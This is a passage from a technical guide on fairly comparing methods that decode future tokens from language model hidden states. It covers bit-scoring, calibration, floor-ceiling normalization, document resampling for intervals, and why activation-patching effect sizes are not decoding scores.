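3. Run two separate comparisons, one in which no method receives the tokens in between and one in which every method does.
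4. Have each method give a probability to every vocabulary entry, and score it by cross-entropy in bits.
5. Allow each method the same number of tuning trials, and make every choice on the validation set.
6. Train at several sizes and publish the curve, along with the number of trained weights and the computation used.
7. Resample documents, not tokens, to get the intervals.

The supplied tokens in step 3 need some care. A linear readout can receive "New" through a second matrix M applied to its embedding:

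scores = W · h + M · e("New") + b

This readout adds the evidence from the state to the evidence from "New", but neither can change how the other is read. When the comparison supplies no tokens, a transplant has to generate its own first token. The researcher can sample several candidates from its output, continue from each, and average the resulting distributions.

Masked completion isn't directly comparable with the other methods when tokens are supplied. If "New" replaces the first placeholder and can attend to the whole text, GPT-J is predicting "York" as it normally would, so the method gets the best score the target allows. Restricting attention so that "New" can attend to only one earlier state makes the method comparable with a transplant. When no tokens are supplied, masked completion can be included without changes, but its score then measures information in the whole cache.

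Scoring in bits would be unfair to methods that weren't trained for the task, since they may rank tokens well but be badly overconfident. One remedy is to divide each method's scores by a single number, a temperature, before the softmax, and fit that number on the validation set. Researchers can also score a trained decoder this way by feeding it the true tokens one at a time and adding up its loss in bits, instead of grading its free text. A decoder that writes good paraphrases will look weak on this test, so text similarity is still worth reporting separately.

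Bits at different offsets aren't directly comparable, because distant tokens are harder for any method to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) handles a similar problem by placing every score between a floor, the score achievable from a declared set of simple inputs, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the full input. In one test, small transformers combined the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. When the data changed so that sampling error dominated, the share of variance explained by a probe fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78 per cent of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82 per cent after it, so the lower raw score did not mean a worse representation.

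For future tokens, the same idea gives

share recovered = (baseline bits − probe bits) / (baseline bits − lowest possible bits)

Suppose a baseline that sees only the last word needs 8 bits at k = 2, the probe needs 5, and the model's own uncertainty is 2. At k = 5 the figures are 9, 7 and 5. The probe's gain over the baseline shrinks from 3 bits to 2, but in both cases it is half the gap between the baseline and the model's uncertainty. This fraction becomes unreliable when the baseline is already close to the lowest possible value. Garg also warns that a ceiling estimated too low makes a probe look better than it is.

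Choosing on the validation set matters most when there are many options. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (Datta, Shatabda and Rahman, 2026) tested frozen models of DNA sequences with up to six ways of combining hidden states and two kinds of classifier. It reports the best result of the whole grid only to show how much the choice matters, and gives a separate result for the option that did best on validation data. With that option, the probes still did nearly as well as fine-tuned models at recognising promoters, but much less well at finding splice sites. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models learn to turn hidden states into words, likewise treats the best of many readouts, chosen after scoring, as an upper bound on what any one of them achieves.

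Researchers can also equalize tuning by fixing one training recipe before the comparison and not adjusting it for any method. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generative Embedding Benchmark*. To compare seven models that turn images into vectors, they trained a separate decoder for each. Every decoder started from the same small language model and made one pass over the same 738,000 conversations at the same learning rate. They also ran the test with no vector, with a vector of zeros and with vectors from the wrong images, and vectors from the correct images beat all three. A fixed recipe works well for comparing representations with one kind of probe, but a single learning rate would be arbitrary across kinds of probe, because a value that works for a matrix may fail for a soft prompt.

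Resampling documents makes the intervals wider and more accurate. If 1,000 test positions include ten from each of 100 documents, and right answers within a document have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what it would be for independent positions, so an interval of ±3.1 points becomes ±4.3. To compare two probes, the researcher should resample the per-document differences between them, so that a document that is hard for both doesn't add noise. This requires a record of every prediction. *Where's the Plan?* compared probes at two positions on the same couplets but hadn't stored which answers were right, so its interval was wider than the data could have supported.

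Retraining each probe with a few random seeds captures variation from training, which resampling the test documents misses. Controls for how much the probe itself contributes to accuracy belong in the same runs, with the same tuning, because a carelessly trained baseline is easy to beat.

### Why an effect size is not a decoding score

The steps above leave out activation patching because its results aren't on the same scale as accuracy. Accuracy measures how well a method predicts the output from an unmodified state, while patching measures how often the output changes after the state is replaced. A patch at the line break that redirects 63 per cent of rhymes therefore can't be compared with a prediction accuracy of 63 per cent.

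Researchers also choose how strong an intervention is. When Jung and colleagues doubled the strength of their steering in OLMo from 16 to 32 standard deviations, the rise in the share of relationship events grew from 17 to 26 percentage points. Both steering directions came from the same probe, with the same score, so a probe's score alone can't determine the size of the steering effect.

The model with the higher probe score can even be the one where intervention fails. Across event types, the probes of Jung and colleagues had an average precision of 0.754 in Gemma and 0.701 in OLMo, yet steering worked in OLMo and not in Gemma. Similarly, the rhyme probes in *Where's the Plan?* worked at the line break in the largest model of each of the three families, but patching there worked only in Gemma-3-27B. The size of an intervention's effect depends heavily on whether later tokens have another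 route to the same information, which a decoding score doesn't measure.

Within one model, Kim and Lee found a direction in word embeddings that separates words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound with more than 99.8 per cent accuracy. They then moved invented words along that direction. The models strongly preferred "a" at the typical value for consonants and preferred "an", but less strongly, at the typical value for vowels. Kim and Lee link the difference to how much more common "a" is in English. The direction's near-perfect accuracy does not reflect this imbalance.

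Expressing the effect in bits doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a state distinguishes two equally likely continuations, "York" and "Diego", so it contains 1 bit about the choice. A patch lowers the probability of "York" from 99 to 1 per cent and raises that of "Diego" from 1 to 99. The KL divergence of the patched distribution from the original one is

0.99 · log₂(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 · log₂(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 6.5 bits

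These 6.5 bits measure how far the output moved. They can't measure the information in the state, because the state contains only 1 bit. If the output didn't depend on the state at all, the divergence would be 0 bits, but the state would still contain 1 bit.

Researchers can still compare probing and patching results by location. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break starts to work around layer 30. If a probe could read the rhyme at the line break from layer 10 onward, the information would be present for about 20 layers before patching it had an effect. If the probe began to succeed only at layer 30, that would be consistent with a single transfer of the rhyme at that depth. Both methods must use the same prompts, positions and layers for this comparison, but their results don't need a common unit.
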